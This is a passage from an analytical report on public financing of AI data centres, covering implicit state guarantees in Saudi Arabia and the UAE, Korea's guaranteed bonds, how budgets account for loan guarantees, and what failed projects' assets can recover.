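Demand is also moving away from the kind of work the Sarvam award supports. Kate estimates that training still uses about 80% of the GPU hours, but that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for access want to run models for their customers. These start-ups need computing every day for years at a predictable price, which a one-off award for a training project does not provide.

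## State-owned funds as owner and lender: the Gulf states

India's government owns a bank that lends to data centres and has put money into a fund that buys shares in them. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) go further. Their sovereign wealth funds, which invest state savings built up largely from oil, own or part-own the companies that build the data centres. Other state bodies lend to these companies, and state-owned firms buy computing from them. A bank can lend to such a company without asking for a credit guarantee, because it assumes the state would not let the company default.

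### Guarantees that nobody has signed

An implicit guarantee is an expectation among lenders that a state will repay a company's debts, or rescue the company before it defaults, although the state has not promised to. An explicit guarantee, like the one in Lanarkshire, is a contract that names the debt and the guaranteed share, and the lender can enforce it in court. Under an implicit guarantee, the state collects no fee and sets no limit on what it might have to pay, but it keeps the right to refuse.

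The best-known test of an unwritten state guarantee in the Gulf came in November 2009, when Dubai World, a conglomerate owned by the government of Dubai, asked its creditors to let it delay its repayments. Many banks had lent on the assumption that the government guaranteed its debts, but a senior finance official then told them that it did not. Two weeks later Abu Dhabi lent Dubai $10 billion, part of which repaid in full a $4.1 billion Islamic bond issued by Dubai World's property arm. The banks agreed to wait up to eight years for their money, at low interest rates. The bondholders and the banks had relied on the same unwritten promise, but the government chose to pay only the bondholders on time.

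The value of an implicit guarantee can therefore change quickly even if nothing happens to the project. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of running out of money without state help, and its lenders would then lose 60% of the debt. On a $1 billion loan, the expected loss is $30 million a year. If lenders think there is a 90% chance the state would step in, the expected loss falls to $3 million. If a policy change lowers their estimate to 50%, the expected loss rises to $15 million, and the company has to pay much more for its next loan.

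Implicit guarantees also create moral hazard, because banks that expect a rescue have less reason to check whether the data centre will find customers. The three banks in Lanarkshire know they would bear a fifth of any loss, assuming proportional cover, whereas a bank lending to a Gulf state company may expect to bear none.

### Saudi Arabia: Humain

Humain is the Saudi state's main AI company. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 to build data centres, rent out computing power and develop AI models. PIF has about $900 billion in assets and, according to the OECD's *HumAIn* (2026), has allocated more than $40 billion to AI-related ventures, including Humain.

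In November 2026 the oil company Aramco acquired 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%. Aramco is putting in about $2.6 billion of cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets, according to the owners' joint statement (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). PIF's deputy governor linked the deal to "further expanding private sector participation". But the Saudi government owns a little over 81% of Aramco, and PIF and its subsidiaries own another 16%, so private investors hold only about 2.5% of Aramco and, indirectly, a little over 1% of Humain.

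PIF had been trying to spend less. *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) quotes Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, who says PIF has been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign". Humain is preparing to list its shares by 2029 and was reported to be seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data-centre fund. A lender could reasonably take this as a sign that the implicit guarantee was weakening. Aramco's investment two months later suggests otherwise, since the state provided more money to Humain through a different company.

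The lender is also a state body. In January 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) agreed non-binding terms to lend Humain up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts of data centres, according to City AM's *HUMAIN and Infra Announce AI and Digital Financing Framework Agreement* (2026). Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Infra signed the first two loans in November, worth up to SR2.5 billion ($667 million). The economy minister, who chairs Infra, and the governor of PIF both attended the signing.

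Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog post, reports that up to $293 million pays for GPUs that draw about 25 megawatts. The other $373 million pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much.

Epoch AI estimates that hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so 25 megawatts of equipment would cost about $750 million, and the chip loan covers roughly 40% of that. CoreWeave's subsidiaries borrow 60–90% of their chips' cost, so Infra is lending fairly cautiously against the chips, unless another lender is covering part of the rest. The risk with the grid loan is that Humain builds only a small part of the planned gigawatt and has to repay a loan for connections it hardly uses. However, substations become obsolete more slowly than chips, and other companies might want the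 power.

If Humain failed to repay Infra, the state would bear the whole loss as a lender, and PIF and Aramco would already have lost their shares. No private bank is involved in these two loans, so a guarantee would have protected nobody.

Much larger loans will have to come from other lenders. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if developers complete only about half of their announced capacity. Infra's two loans equal about 2% of that debt. Some foreign partners may bring their own finance. AirTrunk, a data-centre company owned by Blackstone and Canada's largest pension fund, agreed in October 2025 to work with Humain on projects with an initial investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

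### Who rents Humain's computers

Humain has both state and foreign customers. Aramco, a part-owner, plans to use Humain's computing in its industrial operations. This helps Humain show lenders some steady income, but a lender cannot easily tell whether Aramco is paying a market price or paying extra to support Humain. Anything Aramco pays above the market price is in effect another investment by the state.

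The foreign contracts are more useful evidence of demand, but they are small or preliminary. In October 2026 the AI cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary framework for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast, according to Baxtel's *Data Center News*. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts of the 84-megawatt plan are for an American customer that Humain has not named.

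Humain also plans to create customers by investing in them, through a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more. The fund will back only AI companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates described this to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". As with a purchase commitment, state money ends up paying for computing time, but the state also gets shares in the customer. Some of Humain's apparent outside demand would therefore depend on its own investments. If one of these customers failed, Humain would lose both the value of its shares and the customer's payments for computing, so a careful lender should discount that income.

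### The UAE: G42, Khazna and Stargate

Abu Dhabi's main AI company is G42, whose investors include the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. G42 controls Khazna, which builds and runs data centres. In 2024 Mubadala and G42 also founded MGX, a state-backed investment company that puts much of its money into AI companies and data centres abroad. MGX and the American investment firm Silver Lake bought a minority stake in Khazna in 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX.

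The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. A consortium led by G42 is to build and invest in it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt includes Stargate UAE, which G42 is building and which OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate. Their May 2025 announcement named the builder and the users but not the lenders.

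Any estimate of the state's exposure is therefore incomplete. By Epoch AI's figures, the first 200 megawatts would cost about $8.8 billion, including $6 billion of hardware. If the tenants pay for the hardware, as CoreWeave apparently does in Lanarkshire, G42 and its lenders must finance less than $3 billion. If G42 buys the chips and rents them out, G42 and its lenders must finance the whole amount and bear the risk that the chips become obsolete.

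The Abu Dhabi project's customers are mostly foreign and much larger than Humain's, so rent matters more to its lenders than it does in Saudi Arabia. But Abu Dhabi's MGX also owns shares in OpenAI, the main tenant. If OpenAI got into serious trouble, the shares would lose value and the rent might stop.

Mubadala's backing may also become less important. Hancock reports that G42 has held early talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake, partly to keep its access to advanced American chips. After such a sale, lenders would probably expect less help from Abu Dhabi in a crisis, since the government would be rescuing a company mostly owned by someone else. They would look at the new owner's finances instead. The state would also have given up majority control to secure the chips, which would fit poorly with a policy of sovereign compute.

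### How much is running

Most of the announced capacity does not exist yet. The table shows how far the main projects had progressed by late 2026. The Saudi rows may overlap, because Humain may install the chips from the Nvidia plan at one of the other sites.

| Project | Size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's AMD chips | Not published | Running and serving customers |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | First 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW | Under construction |
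| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Seeking a builder |
| Humain's Nvidia plan | 84 MW | Planned |
| Abu Dhabi campus | First 200 MW of a planned 5 GW | Two buildings finished, equipment being tested |
| Khazna, Ajman | 100 MW | Close to delivery |

Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* reports the launch of the AMD system but not its size. The three companies' joint venture aims to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). All data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026.

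Humain's 2030 target rose from 1.9 gigawatts in September to 3 gigawatts by November. Aramco's contribution of existing assets might account for some of the increase, but Humain has not explained it. Counting only the first phase at Oxagon, the three unfinished Saudi projects in the table total at most 384 megawatts, about 13% of the new target. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the Riyadh construction contract at about $1 billion. At that price per megawatt, building 3 gigawatts would cost about $30 billion, excluding chips.

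In the UAE, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported in December that the first two buildings were complete and entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation. G42 built them within about a year and a half of the May 2025 launch, faster than the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a typical Emirati project, but it still has to get the computers running.

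### What oil revenue changes

A Gulf government can cover losses on a guaranteed loan from savings, while the British or Japanese government would have to use taxes or new borrowing. A $2 billion loss would be about 0.2% of PIF's assets, so PIF could probably absorb the failure of a data centre more easily than most finance ministries could. The country would still lose whatever that money could have earned elsewhere.

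Most of PIF's money is also hard to spend, because it is invested inside Saudi Arabia in companies and construction projects that the fund could not sell quickly. PIF's income depends partly on state transfers and Aramco's dividends. Aramco's total dividends fell from about $124 billion in 2024 to about $85 billion in 2025. PIF's 16% share would have fallen from roughly $20 billion to $14 billion, and the $6 billion difference is more than twice what Aramco is paying into Humain this year.

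A long fall in the oil price would therefore reduce PIF's income, Aramco's cash and the government's budget at the same time. State-owned customers might also cut their spending on computing, so Humain would be most likely to need the implicit guarantee when it was weakest.

The example of the $1 billion loan shows how much this could matter. The company needed help in 5% of years and the state stepped in 90% of the time, so the company defaulted in 0.5% of years. Now suppose oil slumps in one year out of five. The company needs help in 13% of slump years and 3% of other years, and the state steps in 70% of the time in a slump and 95% of the time otherwise. Both averages are the same as before, but the chance of default rises to 0.9%, and the expected loss rises from $3 million to $5.4 million a year.

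Foreign customers reduce this risk, because an American AI company's ability to pay does not depend much on the oil price. This gives Humain a good financial reason to lease half or more of a new site to a foreign tenant, even though doing so leaves less capacity for Saudi users.

War can also affect the state and its projects together. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Reuters reported that the UAE government was reconsidering how and where to build the 5-gigawatt campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to one estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that price, fully insuring a $4.4 billion, 100-megawatt site would cost $220 million.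 Insurers were also offering less cover than before.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume much lower insurance costs in their scenarios, of 0.5% or 1% of the capital spent each year. In a short war, the UAE falls from slightly ahead of the United States to 1.7% behind it in the value of a typical data centre. In a long war, with a year's delay, it falls 7.8% behind and drops to sixth of the ten countries. The UAE's main advantage is speed, so delays hurt it more than higher premiums do. Where owners cannot buy enough insurance, lenders may expect the state to cover war damage too, which would make the state's unwritten promise larger.

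### Export credit for AI chips

Foreign governments could take on some of the risk through export-credit agencies, which are public bodies that lend to overseas buyers of their country's goods or guarantee bank loans to those buyers. Many poorer and middle-income countries have bought aircraft and power stations this way.

Suppose Humain wanted to buy $1 billion of American AI servers. Under international rules that most rich countries follow, it would have to pay at least 15% itself, and the US Export-Import Bank could guarantee a bank loan for up to $850 million. If Humain defaulted, the American government would repay the bank and try to recover the money from Humain. The guarantee would be explicit, but it would come from the country that sells the chips.

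An executive order in July 2025 told US federal agencies to support exports of complete American AI systems with loans, loan guarantees and insurance. One obstacle is that the Export-Import Bank normally limits its support according to how much of a product is made in the United States, and Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips. The bank has looser rules for AI and some other technologies, however. So far, the Gulf chip financing with published terms has come from within the region. Infra's loan for Humain's GPUs involves no export-credit agency.

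Export credit would also shift some of the risk that the chips become obsolete to the exporting country. An American agency might accept this because it would help Nvidia and AMD sell more. The United States already controls the export licences, and the credit would give it another reason to care how Humain was run.

### South Korea's guaranteed bonds

South Korea also has a large state-backed fund, but no oil savings to finance it. When the government launched the National Growth Fund in December 2025, it planned to provide ₩150 trillion (roughly $100 billion) over five years for AI, chips, batteries and other industries, including about ₩30 trillion for AI. Private investors, banks and pension funds are to provide half, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank is to raise the rest by selling government-guaranteed bonds. The money can go into shares, infrastructure or low-interest loans,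 and a national AI computing centre was among the first projects the government listed.

This guarantee is explicit and protects the fund's bondholders. If a data centre failed, the fund would lose its loan or shares, but the government would have to pay the bondholders only if the fund could not. India's guarantee of NaBFID's foreign borrowing works similarly.

Suppose the fund sells ₩10 trillion of bonds and lends ₩1 trillion to each of ten projects. One project fails and the fund recovers 40% of the loan, losing ₩600 billion. If the fund earns half a percentage point more on its loans than it pays on its bonds, the other nine loans bring in ₩45 billion a year and would take more than 13 years to make up the loss. The state would probably have to add money long before then, because a fund that lends at low rates earns little to cover failures.

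The bondholders have no reason to assess the projects, because the state covers their losses in full. The fund's staff and its private co-investors have to do all the checking. In this respect, the bonds are closer to an implicit Gulf guarantee than to the 80% cover in Lanarkshire.

But Korean law requires the National Assembly to consent to state guarantees, so legislators vote on a specific amount before the fund can sell guaranteed bonds. No Gulf legislature has to approve an implicit guarantee for Humain or Khazna, and nobody outside those governments knows how much they would pay if either company defaulted.

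## What guarantees cost the treasury

When South Korea's legislators vote on guaranteed bonds, they know how much the state is promising to repay but not how much it is likely to lose. Fees can make a guarantee look profitable for years before any default.

An IMF seminar paper describes a government that promised to top up a private road's revenue if traffic fell short of the forecast. The promise cost nothing upfront, but the road opened in 2000 with less than half the expected traffic. The government then had to pay tens of millions of dollars every year, and the total could reach $1.5 billion in present value. A credit guarantee covers a loan rather than revenue, but it can also leave a treasury with large, unexpected payments.

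### How budgets record a guarantee

Suppose the state guarantees £200 million of a data centre's debt for five years and charges a fee of 1% a year. The borrower repays nothing until the end of the term, the chance of default is 2% a year, and the state would lose 40% of the debt in a default. A cash budget would show no cost at signing, then £2 million of income a year.

The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires the US government to estimate the cost of a guarantee in advance. Officials forecast the fees, claims and recoveries over the guarantee's life and convert them into today's money, using the interest rate on government bonds of the same length. At a rate of 4%, the expected losses in the example are worth £6.9 million today and the fees £8.4 million, so the government would record a gain of £1.5 million.

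Fair-value accounting starts from the same forecast and adds a charge for market risk, which comes from the whole economy and not from one project. Investors want extra payment for bearing this risk because the losses tend to come when they are already short of money. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) often adjusts for it by multiplying the forecast losses by a factor based on market prices. A factor of two would raise the losses in the example to £13.7 million and turn the £1.5 million gain into a cost of £5.3 million.

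CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* applies both the budget method and the fair-value method to the $1.9 trillion of loans and guarantees that the US government expects to issue that year. The budget method shows a saving of $15.3 billion, or 0.8% of the amount lent, while the fair-value method shows a cost of $51.9 billion, or 2.7%. For loans to businesses, the cost is 0.1% under the budget method and 8.4% at fair value.

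Both methods depend on default forecasts, and for most business loans CBO takes these from the administration that wants to lend. The estimated cost of one group of energy loans for new technologies fell by 10.7 percentage points between the 2026 and 2027 estimates, mainly because the administration expected fewer defaults. The borrowers may be safer, but if defaults exceed the forecast, the law provides the extra money without a new vote in Congress.

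Under EU statistical rules, a one-off guarantee normally stays out of the government's deficit and debt until the lender claims on it, and the payment then counts as spending. A government could therefore guarantee a data centre in 2027 and leave its successor to report the loss in 2031. However, EU law requires member states to publish information on guarantees and other contingent liabilities that could have a large effect on public budgets, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)81*. The UK's National Wealth Fund also books expected losses when it commits the money.

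India's central government may add guarantees worth at most 0.5% of national income in any year. This limit was still in force in February 2026, when the Ministry of Finance's *Statements of Fiscal Policy* (2026) reported that guarantees had grown by about ₹43,600 crore in 2024–25, or 0.13% of national income. The total outstanding was about ₹333,000 crore, or 1.0% of national income, down from 3.3% twenty years earlier.

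### Whether the state bears risk more cheaply

The choice between the budget method and fair value depends on an old dispute about whether risk costs a government anything. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that it costs almost nothing, because the government can divide a loss among all its taxpayers. If 40 million people share a loss of £800 million, each pays £20. Someone who would pay a lot to avoid a 10% chance of losing their house would pay barely more than the expected loss of £2 to avoid a 10% chance of losing £20.

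It might seem that the total would still add up over 40 million people, but it doesn't, because the cost of a risk to one person rises roughly with the square of the amount at stake. Halving each person's share cuts that person's cost to a quarter, so doubling the number of people halves the total. With *n* taxpayers, a simple approximation is:

total cost of risk = *A* × (variance of the project's return ÷ 2*n* + covariance of that return with a taxpayer's other income)

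*A* measures how much people dislike risk. The variance measures how uncertain the project's return is, and the covariance measures how strongly the project tends to do badly when the taxpayer's other income is low. The variance term shrinks towards zero as the number of taxpayers grows, but the covariance term does not depend on the number of taxpayers.

Arrow and Lind's result therefore requires the covariance to be zero. They wrote that the project's returns had to be "independent of other components of national income", and thought this a reasonable assumption for many public investments. Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow Lind Theorem*, lists other conditions, including that the government receives all the project's benefits and pays all its costs. A guarantee of a private loan doesn't meet that condition, because the owners keep the profits.

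Deborah Lucas, a finance economist at MIT, has made the best-known case against applying Arrow and Lind's result to government credit. *The Cost of Risk to the Government* (Lucas and Phaup 2010) gives the example of a government that borrows $100 at 5% to buy shares that return 20% in a boom and lose 2% in a recession, with equal probability. After interest, the government gains $15 in a boom and loses $7 in a recession, an average gain of $4.

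The extra $4 is payment for risk, not free money for the government. Taxpayers have to cover the $7 in a recession, when many of them are already worse off, so they are in effect shareholders. Any of them could have made the same bet by selling government bonds and buying shares, and would have expected the $4 in return for the risk.

Lucas and Phaup also look at whether investors earn extra returns for risks specific to one company. If they did, a government that spread those risks more widely would have an advantage. Most studies find that investors earn little or nothing extra for such risks, probably because they can already spread them cheaply by owning shares in many companies. Investors do earn extra returns for market risk, but spreading that risk over more taxpayers doesn't reduce it.

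In *Valuation of Government Policies and Projects*, Lucas presents evidence that insuring a portfolio of shares against returns below the safe interest rate becomes more expensive as the period gets longer. Lucas offers this in response to another common argument, that a government can wait for markets to recover.

Lucas is also concerned that when officials leave out market risk, a guarantee looks cheaper than a grant that gives the company the same benefit, so ministries rely too much on guarantees. In the £200 million example, a £5.3 million grant would appear in the budget as £5.3 million of spending, while a guarantee worth the same to the company would appear as a £1.5 million gain.

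Fair value has drawbacks too. Adding the extra charge to the budget would make the forecast deficit too high on average, because the treasury doesn't expect to pay that money out. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* notes that a switch could also raise the cost of borrowing for the people and companies the programmes help. A government may also sometimes have a real advantage over private lenders. CBO's examples include markets that are expensive for a new lender to enter, and student loans, which the government can collect in ways private lenders can't.

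A treasury could sensibly use the budget method to forecast its deficit and fair value to choose between a guarantee and a grant. For AI data centres, though, Lucas has the stronger case. Their income depends on an industry that also supports share prices, pensions and tax revenue, so its covariance with the wider economy is unlikely to be close to zero.

### Ten guarantees at once

Suppose a treasury gives ten of these £200 million guarantees. Each borrower has a 9.6% chance of defaulting within the five years (1 − 0.98⁵), and each default costs £80 million after recoveries. The expected loss is 10 × 9.6% × £80 million, or about £77 million.

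That figure stays the same however the defaults are related, but the chance of a very large loss changes. The table compares three cases. In the first, borrowers default independently. The second assumes a 10% chance of an AI slump during the five years. Each borrower has a 50% chance of default in a slump and about a 5% chance otherwise, which gives the same 9.6% overall. In the third, either all the borrowers default or none do.

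| | Independent failures | Shared risk of a slump | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £77m | £77m | £77m |
| Chance of no loss at all | 36% | 53% | 90% |
| Chance of losing £400m or more | 0.1% | 6% | 9.6% |
| Chance of losing £800m | Less than one in a billion | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| Reserve that covers 99% of outcomes | £320m | £560m | £800m |

The more closely the projects are linked, the more likely the treasury is to lose nothing. A minister with ten linked guarantees would probably see five years of fees and no claims, and could easily conclude that the guarantees were safe.

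A portfolio of data centres in ten different towns is less diversified than it may look, because the centres sell much the same service to a few customers. If AI companies earned less than their investors expected, they would struggle to raise money and would buy less computing. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave would lose income at all their sites at once, and some would stop paying rent.

The price of computing would fall for everyone, including data centres whose own tenants were still paying, and banks would become reluctant to refinance any of them. October's fall in CoreWeave's bonds showed that lenders already treat these companies as linked.

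Recoveries would fall too, as in the Lanarkshire example. If 80% of the debt went unrecovered instead of 40%, ten failures would cost £1.6 billion. The treasury would probably also collect less tax from technology companies and their shareholders.

Small-business schemes avoid much of this problem because their borrowers work in many trades. A treasury could get similar protection by also guaranteeing projects that don't depend on AI. If only three of the ten guarantees were for data centres, an AI slump could cost at most £240 million at 40% unrecovered, unless the slump also hurt the rest of the economy.

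### What past guarantees have cost

The widest evidence on contingent liabilities comes from the IMF's *The Fiscal Costs of Contingent Liabilities* (Bova, Ruiz-Arranz and colleagues, 2016). It covers more than 200 cases in 80 countries between 1990 and 2014 in which such a liability came due, at an average cost of 6% of national income. Their VoxEU summary, *Two hundred budget surprises*, reports that a country had one of these episodes about every 12 years, which works out at an average cost of roughly 0.5% of national income a year.

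Most of that cost came from rescuing banks. In a student report at Columbia University that groups the cases by type, financial rescues cost 9.7% of national income on average, while support for private companies outside finance cost 1.7%. The second group is the closest to AI guarantees, but only six of its cases have a known cost. The dataset also covers only liabilities that came due, so it leaves out guarantees that expired without a claim.

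The ¥1.6 trillion guarantee planned for Rapidus is about a quarter of 1% of Japan's national income, so a single AI guarantee is unlikely to cause a fiscal crisis in a large economy.

Bova and colleagues' more useful finding for AI guarantees is that liabilities tend to come due together, after a period of fast growth has ended and when public finances are already getting worse. This is more evidence against Arrow and Lind's assumption. Public debt rose by about 15% of national income around these episodes, although the crises themselves probably caused much of the increase.

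The record of US energy loans is a closer comparison, because they go to a few large projects, some of which use new technology. The Energy Department's main programme, known as Title 17 after part of a 2005 law, can guarantee part of a bank's loan or all of a loan from the Federal Financing Bank, which belongs to the US Treasury. In the second case one public body is insuring another, so the loan is in effect a direct government loan and no private bank shares the loss.

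The Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives results up to September 2025 for Title 17 and for a related programme that lends to makers of advanced vehicles.

| Programme | Paid out | Principal repaid | Interest paid | Lost to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title 17 | $29bn | Over $8bn | Nearly $5bn | Nearly $1bn (3%) |
| Vehicle loans | $20bn | Almost $9bn | Over $1bn | About $0.2bn (1%) |

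More than half of the Title 17 losses came from Solyndra, a solar panel maker that failed in 2011. Its failure cost the government more than $500 million, according to *Energy Dominance Financing 101*, a guide by ClearPath, which supports the programme. With so few loans, one failure can determine the loss rate for years.

The 3% figure is low for loans to unproven projects, but it isn't final, since borrowers still owe about $20 billion of the Title 17 money. The interest isn't all profit, because the government paid interest on the money it borrowed to make the loans.

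The programme is growing quickly, and the government justifies much of the new lending by data centres' need for electricity. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists a $26.5 billion package for two power companies in Georgia and Alabama, and loans to restart two closed nuclear plants. ABC News' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026) links support for new reactors directly to data centres. Patteson's *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (2026) does the same for new power lines. Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates* reports a conditional loan offer to the largest US nuclear operator.

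| Borrower or project | Loan | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | $26.5bn | More than 16 GW of generating capacity |
| Ten large nuclear reactors | $17.5bn | Faster development |
| Constellation | $5bn (conditional) | More output from 15 existing reactors |
| AEP Texas | Up to $3.26bn | About 100 transmission projects |
| Palisades, Michigan | $1.52bn | Restarting a nuclear plant |
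| Crane, Pennsylvania | $1bn | Restarting a nuclear plant |

These loans come to about $55 billion, nearly twice what Title 17 had paid out in total by September 2025. The department expects to commit about $37 billion under the programme in 2026 and $76 billion in 2027.

CBO estimates that the 2027 loans would cost $7.1 billion at fair value, about 9% of the $76 billion lent. Under the budget method, Congress would see a cost of about $0.2 billion for the smaller part of the programme, which covers new technologies, and apparently very little for the larger part.

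The new borrowers are mostly established power companies, which are much safer than Solyndra was. They can also sell electricity to homes and factories if data centres use less than expected. Households could then pay part of the cost of a slump through their bills, even if the treasury lost nothing. The administration wants technology companies to pay for the power supplies and grid connections they need, but it is unclear whether their contracts will last as long as the loans.

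### Fees, reserves, ceilings and publication

A treasury can try to limit these costs, and the portfolio of ten guarantees is a useful test of how well each safeguard works.

A 1% annual fee on £2 billion brings in £20 million a year, or up to £100 million over five years, more than the expected loss of £77 million. But if all ten borrowers failed at the end of the third year, the treasury would have collected at most £60 million against a loss of £800 million. Even a 3% fee, close to the extra interest that investors wanted on bonds for CoreWeave's American data centre, would bring in at most £300 million over five years. Fees can make guarantees profitable on average, but only if the treasury saves the fees or can borrow enough to cover a year of heavy losses.

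A reserve equal to the expected loss, £77 million, wouldn't cover one default. Large governments can borrow, so they don't need to keep £800 million in cash. The main benefit of a reserve is that it makes a ministry give up other spending when it signs the guarantee.

In the US, Congress sets money aside for the estimated cost of some loans. The 2027 budget includes a request for $200 million to support loan guarantees for small and advanced nuclear reactors. That would support $2 billion of lending if officials estimate the cost at 10% of each loan, or $10 billion if they estimate it at 2%. The Department of Energy can therefore guarantee more lending if it forecasts fewer defaults, which is a good reason for another body to make the forecast.

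Borrowers can also pay the estimated cost themselves. The 2027 proposal would bar them from using federally guaranteed loans to do it, because the government would then be guaranteeing the money meant to protect it.

India's ceiling on new guarantees is too loose to limit the risk from data centres. At the level of national income in 2025–26, it would allow about ₹179,000 crore of new guarantees a year. An 80% guarantee on a loan of ₹3,000 crore, the size NaBFID has approved for data centres, would use ₹2,400 crore, so the government could guarantee 74 such loans in one year. Guarantees for railways and data centres also count equally against the ceiling, although those for data centres are probably riskier.

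NaBFID's own loans don't count towards the ceiling, because they aren't guarantees. A strict limit on guarantees could therefore lead a government to lend through its state bank instead, putting as much or more public money at risk. The US has a similar gap. The 2027 budget proposes limiting new guarantees for certain kinds of energy project to $30 billion, but the Department of Energy plans to lend $70 billion that year under a different part of Title 17.

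A cap on the guaranteed amount that depends on any one industry or tenant would work better than a tighter limit on the total. In the portfolio example, limiting AI-dependent guarantees to 30% of the portfolio would do more to prevent an £800 million loss.

Publishing the figures would help outsiders check whether such a rule was needed. India includes a statement of outstanding guarantees in its budget papers, and EU governments publish totals, but totals don't show how likely the guarantees are to fail together. Bova and colleagues found that countries with strong public institutions had costs about 30% below average. Their data can't show how much of this came from openness, since such countries also tend to have better-run banks and more stable economies.

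The National Wealth Fund may have a commercial reason for keeping the Lanarkshire fee private, since other lenders could infer from it how risky the fund thinks DataVita is. But without knowing the fee, nobody outside the fund can tell whether the guarantee contains a subsidy. Once the fund has several data-centre guarantees, it could publish their combined fees and expected losses, along with the share that depends on each tenant, while still protecting its borrowers.

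## What is left when a project fails

A treasury's loss on a guarantee depends partly on how much of the loan the lenders can recover. Most of the recovery comes from selling what the borrower built or finding a new tenant for it. Economists call a facility or machine a stranded asset if it loses most of its value before its owner has recovered the cost.

### What a lender can sell

The parts of a data centre or factory last for very different lengths of time. The lives in the table are rough industry norms.

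| Part | Usual life | What affects its price after a default |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power connection | Decades | How scarce power is, and whether the connection passes to the buyer |
| Building | 30–40 years | Whether another operator wants the location |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | 15–20 years | Whether it suits newer chips |
| AI chips | 7–9 years physically, perhaps 3–6 commercially | The rent they earn, and whether they can stay where they are |
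| Chip-making tools | About 5 years in the accounts, often 20 in use | How many other companies need them |

The power connection is probably the best security. According to *AI Compute Financings*, a guide from the credit-rating agency KBRA, a well-located data centre with scarce power can stay valuable for decades. The buyer of a finished British site also avoids most of the 34 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a typical new one takes. But a grid connection usually depends on a contract with the company that applied for it. If the guarantor sells the land and building without that contract, the buyer may have to apply for power again.

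Cooling holds its value less well, because each generation of chips produces more heat in the same space. Foxconn's figure of 3,557 racks per gigawatt for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems implies about 280 kilowatts a rack, while a rack of H100s, the Nvidia chips that most AI companies were buying in 2023, typically draws around 40 kilowatts. A hall built for H100s could need new cooling to hold the latest chips, and a buyer would deduct that cost from the price.

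Chipmaking tools have the fewest potential buyers. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and export controls stop Chinese firms, which would probably be the most eager bidders, from buying the best machines. If Rapidus failed, its tools might therefore be worth far more to a company that took over the whole factory than at auction.

### How fast chips lose value

AI chips rarely wear out. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud service switched off its last P100 chips in September 2026 after about nine years, and that Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. The hardware still worked in both cases. On a research cluster in Illinois, staff had to replace only 0.36% of A100 chips and 0.82% of H100s a year.

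Most large companies spread the cost of their AI servers over about six years in their accounts, while pessimists think the chips have value for only three. In 2025 Amazon cut this period from six years to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of progress in AI, and Meta was using five and a half. Zeoli thinks the argument about lifespan misses the point, because a chip earns most of its money in its first years. A lender needs to know how much the chip can still earn in the year of the default.

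Rents in October 2026 support the more optimistic view of what chips are worth after a project fails. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying specialist AI cloud companies $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A guarantor that used advertised prices to value chips would overestimate the rent by nearly 30%.

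An H100 rented for 80% of the year at $2.74 an hour brings in about $19,000. If power, space and maintenance cost 50 cents an hour, the owner keeps about $15,000. A chip that cost $30,000 three years ago and has lost 35% of its value every year since would be worth about $8,200, and a buyer at that price would get the money back in less than seven months. Either chips have been losing value more slowly than 35% a year, or buyers expect rents to fall steeply.

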